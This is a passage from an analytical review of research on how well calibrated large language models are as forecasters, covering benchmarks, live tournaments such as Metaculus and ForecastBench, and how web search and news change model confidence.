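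*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that longer reasoning raised small models' confidence more than their accuracy on questions designed to mislead, but warns against treating this as a general law. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found no overall trend with reasoning effort across nine models. Four showed a significant effect, but not all in the same direction. In that study, ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so at most 44% of the time for any model at any setting, so the models were severely overconfident however long they reasoned.

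*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort on 90 Polymarket questions that resolved in May 2026. An ordinary forecasting program with web search did markedly worse at low effort. This suggests that some reasoning helps, but the amount of searching also changed with effort, so the two effects are hard to separate.

These results are consistent if reasoning helps when a model can work towards an answer or find reasons for doubt, but mainly gives it more chances to become confident in a guess when the answer is an isolated fact it never learned. Forecasting questions fall between these cases, because a model can reason about how often governments lose votes of confidence but can't deduce last week's news. To test whether longer reasoning is itself harmful, researchers could run the same model at several effort settings, without search,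 on questions from after its cutoff, and check that it understood which probability to give.

### Chance and linked outcomes

With 300 questions and an accuracy of about 65%, each KalshiBench overconfidence figure has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Claude's 4.5 points could therefore be chance, but the other four models' figures are too large to be explained by chance. The differences among those four are mostly too small to rank them.

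Chance also raises ECE in samples of this size. A perfectly calibrated forecaster that gave the same probabilities as Claude on 300 KalshiBench questions would still have an average ECE of about 0.06, half of Claude's.

Both calculations assume that the questions are independent. Often they aren't, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out, because a single event such as an election can decide many of them. If questions come in groups of m, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of r, then n questions carry about as much information as

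n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, 300 questions are worth only 100, and the margin on overconfidence grows from 5 points to 9. KalshiBench limits this by taking at most two questions from any recurring series, but different series can still depend on the same event. The conjecture study shows how easily this happens, since at least five of the model's successes came from only two mathematical arguments.

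Linked outcomes can also put an overconfident model at the top of a ranking. Imagine a test in which every question depends on an election with two equally likely outcomes. A model that gives 50% on every question has a Brier score of 0.25. A model that gives 90% to everything that would follow from one side winning scores 0.01 if that side wins and 0.81 if it loses. Its average is 0.41, which is much worse, but it beats the first model half the time. If the test includes many models, the top scorer will probably be one that was overconfident about the side that happened to win. Paleka and colleagues don't know whether current models behave this way. They recommend testing over several separate periods, with a new starting date each time, so that no single event determines the ranking.

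Adding more models doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. In the Polymarket study, the errors of the four Claude models had an average correlation of 0.53 before the cutoff and 0.75 after it.

### Which questions get into the test

Researchers who test on past events can only use questions that have already resolved, and this can distort the results. Paleka and colleagues give the example of whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. By 2024, the question could have resolved yes but not no. Suppose there are 100 such questions and each event has a 30% chance of happening by 2036. If five have happened by 2024, a test of resolved questions includes only those five. Correct forecasts of 30% would then seem far too low, because every event in the test happened. In one earlier data set, Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early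 like this.

Questions written from news articles have a different bias, because journalists mostly report things that happened. This affects Daily Oracle, the benchmark that showed a gradual decline in accuracy from 2020 to 2024. Paleka and colleagues found that even simple classifiers could get more than 80% of its true-or-false questions right by exploiting shortcuts. They also judge that over 90% of the questions are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, such as whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit.

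A test may also give a model more help than the researchers intended. If a question was already open on a forecasting site before the cutoff, the model's training text may include people's predictions. The text may also cover events after the model's stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o when Biden met Xi in 2023, and it replied that it knew of no such meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, a month later than the stated one, it gave the correct date of 15 November. This could have been a guess, since press reports in October had discussed a possible meeting, but the model may also have had later information that it does not normally reveal.

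Mistakes in the recorded outcomes matter most for very confident forecasts. If 3% of outcomes are recorded incorrectly, events that happen 99% of the time will appear to happen only 96% of the time, and a model that correctly gives 99% will look overconfident.

### When good calibration is worth little

A model's forecasts can be well calibrated and still give a user almost no information. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites and 0.5% to each of the rest. If one of the favourites becomes pope, the outcome rate is 20% among the favourites and zero among the others, so the second forecaster has a calibration error of about 0.01. The second set of forecasts is still more useful, and the Brier score, where lower is better, reflects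 this at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the first.

The ECEs near 0.04 for models with news and market prices should also be read with care, because it's much easier to be well calibrated about long shots than about close contests. The 1,367 events in that test contain 72,136 separate yes-or-no markets, an average of 53 per event, and extreme probabilities were common.

### Differences between subjects

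Few of these tests have enough questions to compare subjects. Nel reports that Claude did well on entertainment, sport and elections but struggled with cryptocurrency and science. The science result comes from one question, and Claude got 4 out of 11 cryptocurrency questions right, which is compatible with a true accuracy from 15% to 65%. The Polymarket study has 178 later questions on cryptocurrency and 243 on sport, and all four Claude models had better Brier scores on cryptocurrency than on sport.

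Even those larger samples don't show which subject the models are more skilled at forecasting, because the outcomes may be more lopsided in one than in the other. Nel's figures include the share of questions in each subject that resolved yes, so readers can check this.

| Subject (number of questions) | Claude's accuracy | Accuracy of always saying "no" | Claude's Brier score | Brier score of the base rate |
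|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport (83) | 76% | 65% | 0.193 | 0.227 |
| Entertainment (47) | 79% | 64% | 0.187 | 0.231 |
| Elections (24) | 75% | 79% | 0.172 | 0.165 |

Of the three categories, Claude had its best Brier score on elections but did worst there compared with the base rate. Its forecasts on sport and entertainment seemed to contain useful information, though the samples are still small.

Those figures are about how much Claude knew, and there is even less evidence on how calibration varies by subject. dynomight found GPT-4 well calibrated on sport and very badly calibrated on questions about Manifold users' private plans. Each of the 16 subjects was split into 20 probability groups with only about 16 forecasts per group, so only large differences like that one mean much. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports that the calibration of betting markets also differs by subject, and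 that pooling the subjects can hide the differences.

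## How do AI entrants do in live forecasting tournaments?

In a live tournament, entrants forecast events that haven't happened yet. Neither training nor search can reveal the outcomes, so researchers don't have to trust a published training cutoff or ask a model to ignore what it has learned. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that in tests on past events, answers can leak through both the training text and the documents a model reads. The forecasting company FutureSearch had models research questions as of past dates and saw no sign that Claude Opus 5 knew the outcomes. But it notes that the model's training had ended closer to those dates, so the model may have known the period's news better and chosen better searches. In a live tournament that advantage is fair, because anyone using the model would have it too.

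The drawback is that a tournament usually tests a whole system, and the language model is only one part of it.

### From question to forecast

Metaculus runs a series of tournaments for forecasting bots and enters some simple ones of its own. *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) describes how Metaculus's own bots work. Each bot gives a language model the question, some background, the exact rules for deciding the outcome, a summary of recent news from a search, and today's date, so the model doesn't have to guess the year. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world mostly changes slowly. The model writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way each answer could come about, and then gives a probability. The bot runs this process five times and submits a combination of the five probabilities.

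Stronger entrants do more to research and refine their forecasts. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 tournament, runs several kinds of search at once and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle a question. Metaculus' newsletter post *FutureEval* reports that winners used an average of 1.7 research sources, compared with 1.0 for other entrants. Most winners also combined several forecasts, applied a statistical correction and limited how extreme their probabilities could be.

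Search gives the system knowledge, but the other steps can change its confidence without adding any. The reminder about slow change should lower the probability it gives to unusual outcomes, which probably helped in spring, when 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved no. Taking the median of several forecasts limits the influence of outliers. If five runs give 55%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 97%, the median is 75%, and it would still be 75% if the highest were 81%.

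The statistical correction is often Platt scaling. *Automated Oracle*, a survey of forecasting systems, gives the formula as

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + exp(A·f + B))

Here f is the original forecast, p, which we can write as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A and B come from fitting the curve to questions with known outcomes, so the correction assumes that new questions resemble those. With f in log-odds and B at 0, an A of −1.5 turns 75% into 84%, while an A of −0.7 turns it into 68%. Developers have to fit the curve to their own system because uncorrected models err in different directions. The survey cites a 2024 study by Halawi and colleagues in which models rarely gave probabilities below 10% or above 90%. It also cites one from the same year by Schoenegger and colleagues, in which models gave events an average probability of 57% but only 45% of them happened.

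A bot's final forecast may therefore differ considerably from what its model would tell a user who simply asked. The setup around the model also matters more than it used to. The best of Metaculus's simple bots came 2nd out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th out of 134 that autumn and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus estimates that a good setup improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, provided the model is already one of the best.

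### The Metaculus bot tournaments

The spring 2026 tournament had 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros and chooses for their records on the site, answered 99 of them. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots had only the last hour and a half, and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, so no bot could get onto the team through luck on the 99. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

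Metaculus compares the teams with a head-to-head score:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

The score compares the probabilities that the bot team and the Pro team gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it 49% and the Pros 60%, the score is about −20. An average of zero means that the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
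|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The summer interval is estimated from the reported p-value of 0.935, and the same calculation reproduces the published interval for spring.

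The bots showed no clear progress against the Pros until mid-2025, then nearly caught up within a year. Chance is very unlikely to explain this gain, since the intervals for the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 don't overlap. The summer result is a statistical tie. The average difference is closer to zero than in spring, but the interval is wider, and either team could be 6 points better.

The tie also applies only to the ten best bots combined. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the average entrant was much worse. When Wilson ranked bots and Pros as individuals, Pros took the first four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

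### How much overconfidence could a tie hide?

Like the Brier score, the head-to-head score combines calibration with knowledge. We can still work out roughly what overconfidence would have cost the bots. GPT-5.2 seems to have had about 80% confidence on the Kalshi questions in KalshiBench, and got about 65% right. A forecaster like that loses about 6 points per question to one who knows just as much but gives 65%:

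100 × [0.65 × ln(0.65/0.80) + 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.20)] ≈ 6

That is about the margin of error on the summer result. So the bots could have been 15 points more overconfident than the Pros and still tied with them, either by luck or because they knew more.

Extreme overconfidence would be much easier to detect. Suppose the bots give a 99% chance to events that the Pros give 90%. The bots gain about 10 points each time such an event happens, but lose 230 each time one doesn't, which wipes out the gains from 24 successes.

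The spring results hint that the bots were more cautious than the Pros. The Pros scored higher on 64% of the questions, but the averages were close because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. We would expect this if the Pros were usually more confident in the likelier outcome. For example, if the Pros give 95% and the bots 85% to events that happen 90% of the time, the Pros win nine questions in ten by 11 points and lose the tenth by 110, which leaves the bots slightly ahead. Another possible explanation is that some of the bots' large wins came from numerical questions, where the size of a win depends on how narrow a range each team gave. The bots outscored the Pros by 3.5 points on numerical questions and trailed them by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions.

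The spring tournament also offers evidence on whether longer reasoning makes models overconfident. Metaculus ran eight models at both normal and higher reasoning effort, and all eight did better at the higher setting. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points against the other Metaculus bots at high effort, compared with 4.6 at normal effort. This score is also logarithmic, so a large rise in overconfidence would have lowered it. Because all eight pairs answered the same questions, their agreement is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would provide, but it is still good evidence that more reasoning helps when a model has news to reason about.

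GPT-5.1 did best of the 65 models and configurations that Metaculus entered, even though its training text ended in September 2024, more than a year before the first question. An old cutoff apparently doesn't much hurt the forecasts of a system that can search.

### The Metaculus Cup

Bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions that is open to everyone. In spring 2026, people came first and second, and an AI system from Preseen came third (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026). By 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). They finished in the top two places when the contest ended in September (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026), which was the first time an AI had won the Cup.

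Fifty questions are too few to show who is best. In the spring bot tournament, the top ten bots' average scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, and each had an uncertainty interval about 8.5 points wide after up to 297 questions. With fifty questions, the interval would be about 21 points wide, several times the gap between first and tenth place. When questions are linked, an overconfident entrant can also win by luck, especially in so short a contest. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

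Rankings also depend on how many questions entrants answer. One of Metaculus's simple bots, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. But *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that only 54 entrants answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among them, slightly below the middle.

### ForecastBench and Prophet Arena

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, keeps adding questions about unresolved events. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for the superforecasters in October 2025. By July 2026 the gap had probably closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters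 on ForecastBench*.

The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable over time and has planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is reasonable. I would give more weight to the Metaculus tournaments because people and bots answered the same questions within the same three days.

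A second criticism, which matters more for calibration, is that entrants see the market price on the ForecastBench questions that come from prediction markets. *The Copier Line* compares 527 forecasters with a rule of repeating that price, and finds that 442 did worse and none of the other 85 demonstrably did better. A system's good calibration on these questions is therefore weak evidence of how well calibrated it would be without a price, as with the Kalshi forecasts that had market prices.

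The same critique shows that ForecastBench's published index can't track progress over time. The superforecasters' underlying score has stayed the same since July 2024, but their index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the reference value used for scaling changed.

Prophet Arena, the benchmark behind Yang and colleagues' 2025 Kalshi results, deals with part of this problem by giving every model the same news and market prices, so differences between models can't come from better searching. It also has each model bet against the market in a simulation. A model that copies market prices gets a good Brier score but makes no profit, so the bets test whether its forecasts contain information that the market price doesn't. *Automated Oracle* notes that Brier score and profit can rank models differently.

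### The 2026 World Cup

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) used both measures on the same forecasts. They asked four AI assistants with web search about each of the 104 matches roughly 24 hours before it started. Each assistant gave probabilities for a win by either side and for a draw after 90 minutes, and could bet up to 100 imaginary dollars. Bookmakers' odds, with the profit margin removed, served as a fifth forecaster.

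The Brier score here adds up the squared errors for all three possible results, so a forecast that gives each a one-third chance scores 0.667. The average confidence column is estimated as accuracy minus the expected calibration error (ECE). The study found that every model was underconfident in its top pick, and the estimate is exact if that held at all levels of confidence.

| Forecaster | Right picks | Brier score | ECE | Average confidence (estimate) | Return on bets |
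|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.4% | 0.471 | 0.116 | 55% | −18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.3% | 0.473 | 0.111 | 57% | +8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 0.483 | 0.068 | 59% | +4% |
| Grok | 68.3% | 0.471 | 0.097 | 59% | +10% |
| Betting market | 68.3% | 0.469 | – | – | – |

The four models chose the same result in 92% of matches, and their probabilities had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the market's. None had a better Brier score than the market. Combining the four would have helped little, because they mostly got the same matches wrong. Gemini got 36 matches wrong and the models disagreed on eight, so all four must have been wrong on at least 28.

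Ding, Guo and Xu conclude that the models differ in calibration, but the evidence is thin. With 104 matches, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically have an ECE of about 0.08 from chance alone. Gemini and Grok also seem to have had the same average confidence. If so, Gemini's ECE was lower than Grok's only because three fewer of its picks won, which brought its accuracy closer to its confidence. Gemini also had the worst Brier score of the four models.

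The underconfidence, too, may reflect the tournament rather than the models, because favourites did unusually well at this World Cup. Teams whose market odds implied about a 48% chance of winning won 62% of the time, and those at about 62% won 78%. Forecasts that matched the odds would therefore have looked underconfident, and the same forecasts might have looked overconfident in a tournament with more upsets.

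The bets test the small differences between the models' forecasts and the market's. Three of the four models lost money when they bet against the market's favourite, and Grok's profit on such bets came from only five of them. Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast but bet against the favourite 58% of the time, and tended to stake more when it was less confident. Betting $100 on the favourite in every match returned 10%, about as much as the best model. So the models gave reasonable probabilities mainly when they agreed with the market, and there is no good evidence that they could identify when the market was wrong.

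### What tournaments leave out

Every match in this study took place after the models' cutoffs, but football matches are a familiar kind of event, with a long record of results and bookmakers' odds for each match. Many tournament questions are similar. Metaculus asked about the average price of petrol in April 2026 and where March 2026 would rank among the warmest on record, and forecasters can start from past figures for both. Some questions are less familiar, such as whether the US government would list Anthropic as a supply chain risk on 1 May 2026 (it did). But even then, someone had thought of the possibility, written rules for deciding the outcome and set a date. Forecasters who receive such a question therefore already know that the event is worth considering, a hint they would not have before a real surprise.

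Bots can also forecast poorly on the few unusual questions without much effect on their average score. Suppose that five of the 99 questions that bots and Pros share are about something truly new, and the bots give 30% to the actual outcome where the Pros give 50%. The bots score 51 points lower than the Pros on each, but this lowers their average by only 2.6 points, well within the margin of error. To measure confidence on novel events, Metaculus would have to label such questions in advance and collect many more of them.

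Questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" may be harder for AI systems. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes tests by the Forecasting Research Institute from about a year earlier, in which AI did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute told Alexander that AI had probably improved since then but was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions.

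Good forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. Alexander cites a forecast from summer 2026, in which leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. One such example proves little, since about one in twenty events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance should happen. But Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and bad luck doesn't easily explain repeated errors in the same direction. Both humans and AIs made this mistake, so the cause may be a shared habit, such as expecting change to continue at its past rate.

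## Does giving a model newer information repair its confidence?

A model that can search the web can forecast well long after its training cutoff, as GPT-5.1 did in the Metaculus tournament. But search only supplies information. The model still has to judge how much each article should change its forecast, and it can adjust too much or too little.

### How retrieval works and where it fails

Many forecasting systems follow a design that Halawi, Zhang and colleagues described in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024). A language model first writes search queries about the whole question and about parts of it, which for an election might include polls, campaign money and the economy. News services return articles, and a cheaper model rates the relevance of each from its title and first 250 words. The system drops the low-rated articles and summarises the rest. The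 forecasting model then reads up to 15 summaries, writes arguments for both outcomes, checks for overconfidence and gives a probability. The system combines six such forecasts.

On 914 questions from after the models' cutoffs, this system had a Brier score of 0.179, against 0.149 for the human crowd. Without news or extra training, it scored 0.206. Adding news lowered its score to 0.186, and training on good forecasts lowered it further to 0.179, so most of the improvement came from the news.

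Halawi and colleagues report that the system was also well calibrated, and that most of its calibration error came from underconfidence. (The paper's calibration error of 0.42 looks like a misprint, since its square would account for nearly the whole Brier score.) As questions neared resolution and the evidence became decisive, the crowd's score improved faster than the system's. The researchers suspect that safety training taught the model to hedge.

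A model's confidence can go wrong at several points when it searches for newer information. The search may find nothing relevant, or it may find pages that are out of date or false. The model may read a correct page and keep its old answer, or it may read a weak page and treat its evidence as almost conclusive.

For simple facts, most failures happen before the model weighs any evidence. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025; since updated with tests from August 2026) asked four models from OpenAI and Anthropic 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' training cutoffs, such as who now runs a company. The models had built-in search and used it on 88% to 94% of the questions, but got only 61% to 71% right. They got none right when they didn't search.

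Kale then checked a sample of the searches that led to wrong answers. Badly worded queries caused 39% to 47% of these failures, depending on the model, and poor or outdated sources caused 40% to 53%. The model found the right information but failed to use it in only 7% to 16%. When Kale gave the same models a summary of the top two Google results instead, they got 85% to 91% right.

### How far should a forecast move?

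Bayes' rule gives the standard answer. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if it will happen) / P(evidence if it won't)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a company's chief executive will leave this year. A newspaper then reports that the board is looking for a successor. Suppose such a report appears in 60% of cases where the executive leaves and 10% of cases where they stay. The report is six times as likely when the executive leaves, so the odds become 6 to 4 and the probability rises to 60%.

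If a second newspaper only copies the story from the first, it would have run the story either way, so the ratio is 1 and the forecast should stay at 60%. A forecaster who treats the second report as independent multiplies the odds by six again and reaches 90%. An old article that the forecaster has already taken into account should also leave the forecast unchanged.

*BASIL* (2025) tests models against this rule by asking separately for the probability of an event, the probability of the evidence with and without the event, and the probability of the event given the evidence. The last number should follow from the others. A model could pass this test and still forecast poorly, because its estimate of how often boards look for successors could be wrong even if its numbers are consistent.

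### EvolveCast

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, used human forecasters as the standard instead. Their benchmark, EvolveCast, has 1,613 pairs of a yes-or-no Metaculus question and a news article. They took new comments on a question as a sign that something had happened. For each comment, they searched articles from the week before and kept the one closest in meaning to the comment.

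Yuan and colleagues gave each model the question twice, first with the date the question opened and then with the date and headline of the news. Both times, the model rated the event's likelihood from 1 to 10. They compared the change in its rating with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast between the same dates. They used the community's forecast instead of the actual outcome because a sensible change can move a forecast away from what eventually happens. For example, if a committee approves a bill, a forecaster should raise their estimate of the chance that it passes, even if it later fails.

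The researchers tested three small reasoning models, with up to 8 billion weights, and an ordinary counterpart of each. The models' stated forecasts moved in the same direction as the crowd's (up, down or not at all) in only 22% to 35% of cases. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that models often get the direction right. The reasoning models did better than their counterparts, and the best model reached 49% when the prompt asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. The two larger reasoning models did worse when given all the headlines since the question opened instead of only the latest. They more often predicted a rise when the crowd's forecast hadn't moved.

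Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models changed their forecasts too little, but their published figures don't establish this. The average squared difference between a model's change and the crowd's was about 0.025, which corresponds to a typical gap of 16 percentage points. A model would get the same score whether its forecast changed by 16 points more than the crowd's or 16 points less. As Jhang notes in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), the main results in Yuan and colleagues' paper don't directly compare the sizes of the changes.

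The comparison is also uneven because the crowd's change reflects everything that happened after the question opened, while the model received only a single headline in the main test. Since the model had less information, a smaller change may well be right.

Yuan and colleagues also put the crowd's forecasts through the formula from their earlier FORECAST study, which turns a rise from 60% to 90% into one from 57% to 70%. This shrinks the changes in the crowd's forecasts, so it would tend to hide cases where the models update too little. More worryingly, the formula starts from the probability of whatever actually happened, so on a question that resolved "no", a fall in the chance of "yes" counts as a rise. If the models' ratings stayed as the chance of "yes", the crowd's changes would be reversed relative to the models' on all such questions, which might explain some of the low agreement.

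Some evidence suggests that models change their forecasts too much when given new information. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) notes that expert forecasters make small, frequent changes, and reports preliminary tests in which models changed their forecasts more when they read opposing articles.

Current models do respond to new information. Jhang gave 15 model setups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, short everyday scenes and asked how probable a conclusion was. For example, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but rain is less likely if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. Adding one sentence moved the probability in the right direction by 16 to 29 points on average. Nobody has established how far it should have moved, so this doesn't show whether the models adjusted too little or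 too much.

Jhang also attributed the new sentence to an unnamed person ("Someone said that..."). This reduced the average move by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 setups. Part of the reduction came from forecasts that moved in the wrong direction, at least in the seven setups where Jhang reports this. Hearsay should move a forecast less, but a vague source doesn't justify moving it the wrong way.

### When documents contradict memory

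Bayes' rule also explains why a model can remain overconfident about an old fact after a search. Suppose a model assigns a 99% probability to the governor named in its training data still being in office, and then reads a page that names someone else. If it treats such a page as 20 times as likely if the governor has changed than if not, the odds of a change rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of only 17%. A model that had allowed for an election since its cutoff might have started with a 20% probability of a change, which the same page would raise to 83%.

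Experiments in which documents contradict a model's memory show a similar pattern. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), models rely on memory for well-known facts and on documents when their confidence is low. *Task Matters* (2025) found that every model did worse when it had to answer from a text that contradicted its memory. The less plausible the text seemed, the more the models relied on memory.

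That helps protect against false documents, but true reports of events after the cutoff can seem implausible too. The better a model knows the old answer, the less plausible the new one will seem. In an extreme case, Gemini 3 Pro took real news from 2026 for possible satire.

When a model has no information about an event from training, it may instead accept false evidence too readily. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) gave six models conflicting evidence in two languages. They were least accurate when they had no correct memory of the subject in either language, because they had nothing to check the misleading evidence against. The same model could therefore keep naming a former governor despite newer information, yet accept false claims about a company founded last month.

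*NOVA* (2026) proposes training models to answer from memory when documents contradict each other or what the model has learned, and to adjust their confidence accordingly. The paper acknowledges that this memory may be out of date. If a fact changed after the cutoff, the model would return to its outdated answer, so its confidence would need to be much lower.

These experiments often use documents that researchers have altered to create a conflict. In Kale's test, which used real pages, models seldom ignored the right answer once they had found it. In ordinary use, poor searching may therefore matter more than models ignoring what they find, at least for plain facts that many websites report.

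### When news helps and when it harms

No published page contains the answer to a forecasting question, so the model has to judge what the news implies. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) tested how well models do this on 150 questions from January to July 2025, after the models' cutoffs. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 answered each question once without news and once with up to ten news snippets from before the question opened. The table shows their average accuracy.

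| Subject (25 questions each) | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sport | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Across all subjects, accuracy was 64% without news and 62% with it. Much of the large variation between subjects could be chance, because the fall in entertainment amounts to three or four questions per model and all four models answered the same questions.

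The paper also reports Brier scores and calibration errors, but some have the same problem as KalshiBench's. The prompt asked for a yes or no and a "confidence", which the scoring treated as the probability of yes. On geopolitics without news, GPT-4.1 got 88% right and had a Brier score of 0.40. If its confidence numbers had been probabilities of yes that agreed with its answers, its score could have been no worse than 0.34 (0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1). The accuracy figures don't depend on how the models interpreted "confidence".

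Karkar and Chopra name three ways in which news misled models. The first is recency bias. Asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6050 on 13 June, a model without news answered no, with a confidence of 0.34. Given recent headlines about record highs, it answered yes, with a confidence of 0.54. The second is what they call rumour overweighting. A model correctly rated it unlikely that US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, but changed its answer after reading that a rise to 150% was likely. The third is definition drift, in which the model misinterprets the subject of the question. When the question was when applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open, the search returned mostly pages about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model took the question to be about the show.

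The trucking case is clearly an error, since those pages were irrelevant to the question. The share index case is less clear, because 54% is not a very confident forecast and record highs are some reason to expect a higher price. Karkar and Chopra chose these examples knowing the outcomes, and similar reasoning must sometimes have corrected a wrong answer.

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) is a larger test in which ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and closing, with and without search, and without seeing the market price. Its skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's, so zero means the model did as well as the market. Search improved every model's overall score but lowered the score in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and point in time.

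Search helped all ten models on economic data and on sport, but hurt seven on politics and six on science and technology. GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market on politics without search, at −0.005, and fell to −0.484 with it. Each subject has only 30 markets, but the pattern partly agrees with Karkar and Chopra's results, which showed gains in sport and economics and none in technology. One possible reason is that searches about sport and the economy turn up past results and official figures, while much political coverage is speculation.

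Small models may become more likely to answer yes when given almost any relevant article. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested two models with 7 and 8 billion weights on 500 ForecastBench questions, 15% of which resolved yes. It used archived news from before each forecast date.

| Model | Average forecast | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no news | 33% | 0.183 | 0.707 | 0.159 |
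| Qwen2.5 7B, with news | 49% | 0.343 | 0.722 | 0.250 |
| Hermes 3 8B, no news | 42% | 0.270 | 0.719 | 0.192 |
| Hermes 3 8B, with news | 48% | 0.325 | 0.750 | 0.226 |

With news, both models became slightly better at telling which events would happen, but their calibration got worse. In each row, the calibration error is almost exactly the average forecast minus 15%, so nearly all of it comes from forecasts that were too high. A prompt that stressed base rates, combined with a stricter choice of articles, lowered Qwen's average forecast with news to 39%. Forecasting from each article separately and taking the median also improved Qwen's Brier score, from 0.250 to 0.222, which suggests the model was treating each article as if it were new evidence.

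Other results suggest that models have difficulty judging sources. Lu and Zhang found that fabricated articles moved forecasts by the same amount regardless of which publisher's name they carried. Jhang's survey of related work cites a study in which models preferred institutional sources until a less credible source repeated its claim several times.

Larger models with good sources are often underconfident instead. Yang and colleagues found that models were reluctant to give extreme probabilities even when the prompt included both news and market prices. In TimeSeek, every model did much worse than the market shortly before the market closed and when market prices implied near certainty. Models may therefore overreact to weak evidence and underreact to decisive evidence, and a model that did both could look well calibrated on average.

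### Does search raise confidence more than accuracy?

Newer information can repair a model's confidence, but that depends on how confident the model was to begin with. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng et al., 2026) compared a small Qwen model answering from memory with the same model using search, and with a version trained to search. On questions that all three got wrong, average confidence rose from 88% without search to 95% in the version trained to search on one set of factual questions, and from 86% to 97% on a second set. A tool for running code had the opposite effect on mathematics problems, perhaps because code that fails gives a clear warning, while a search nearly always returns something.

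Xuan and colleagues conclude that search causes severe overconfidence. But on the first set, accuracy also rose, from 16% to 43%. If the model was at least as confident in its correct answers as in its errors, its average confidence was already so high that it can't have risen by more than 12 points. That is less than the rise in accuracy, so the model became less overconfident overall. On the second set, accuracy rose by only 9 points, so overconfidence may have grown. Either way, users are worse off in one respect, because the model is more confident in the errors that remain.

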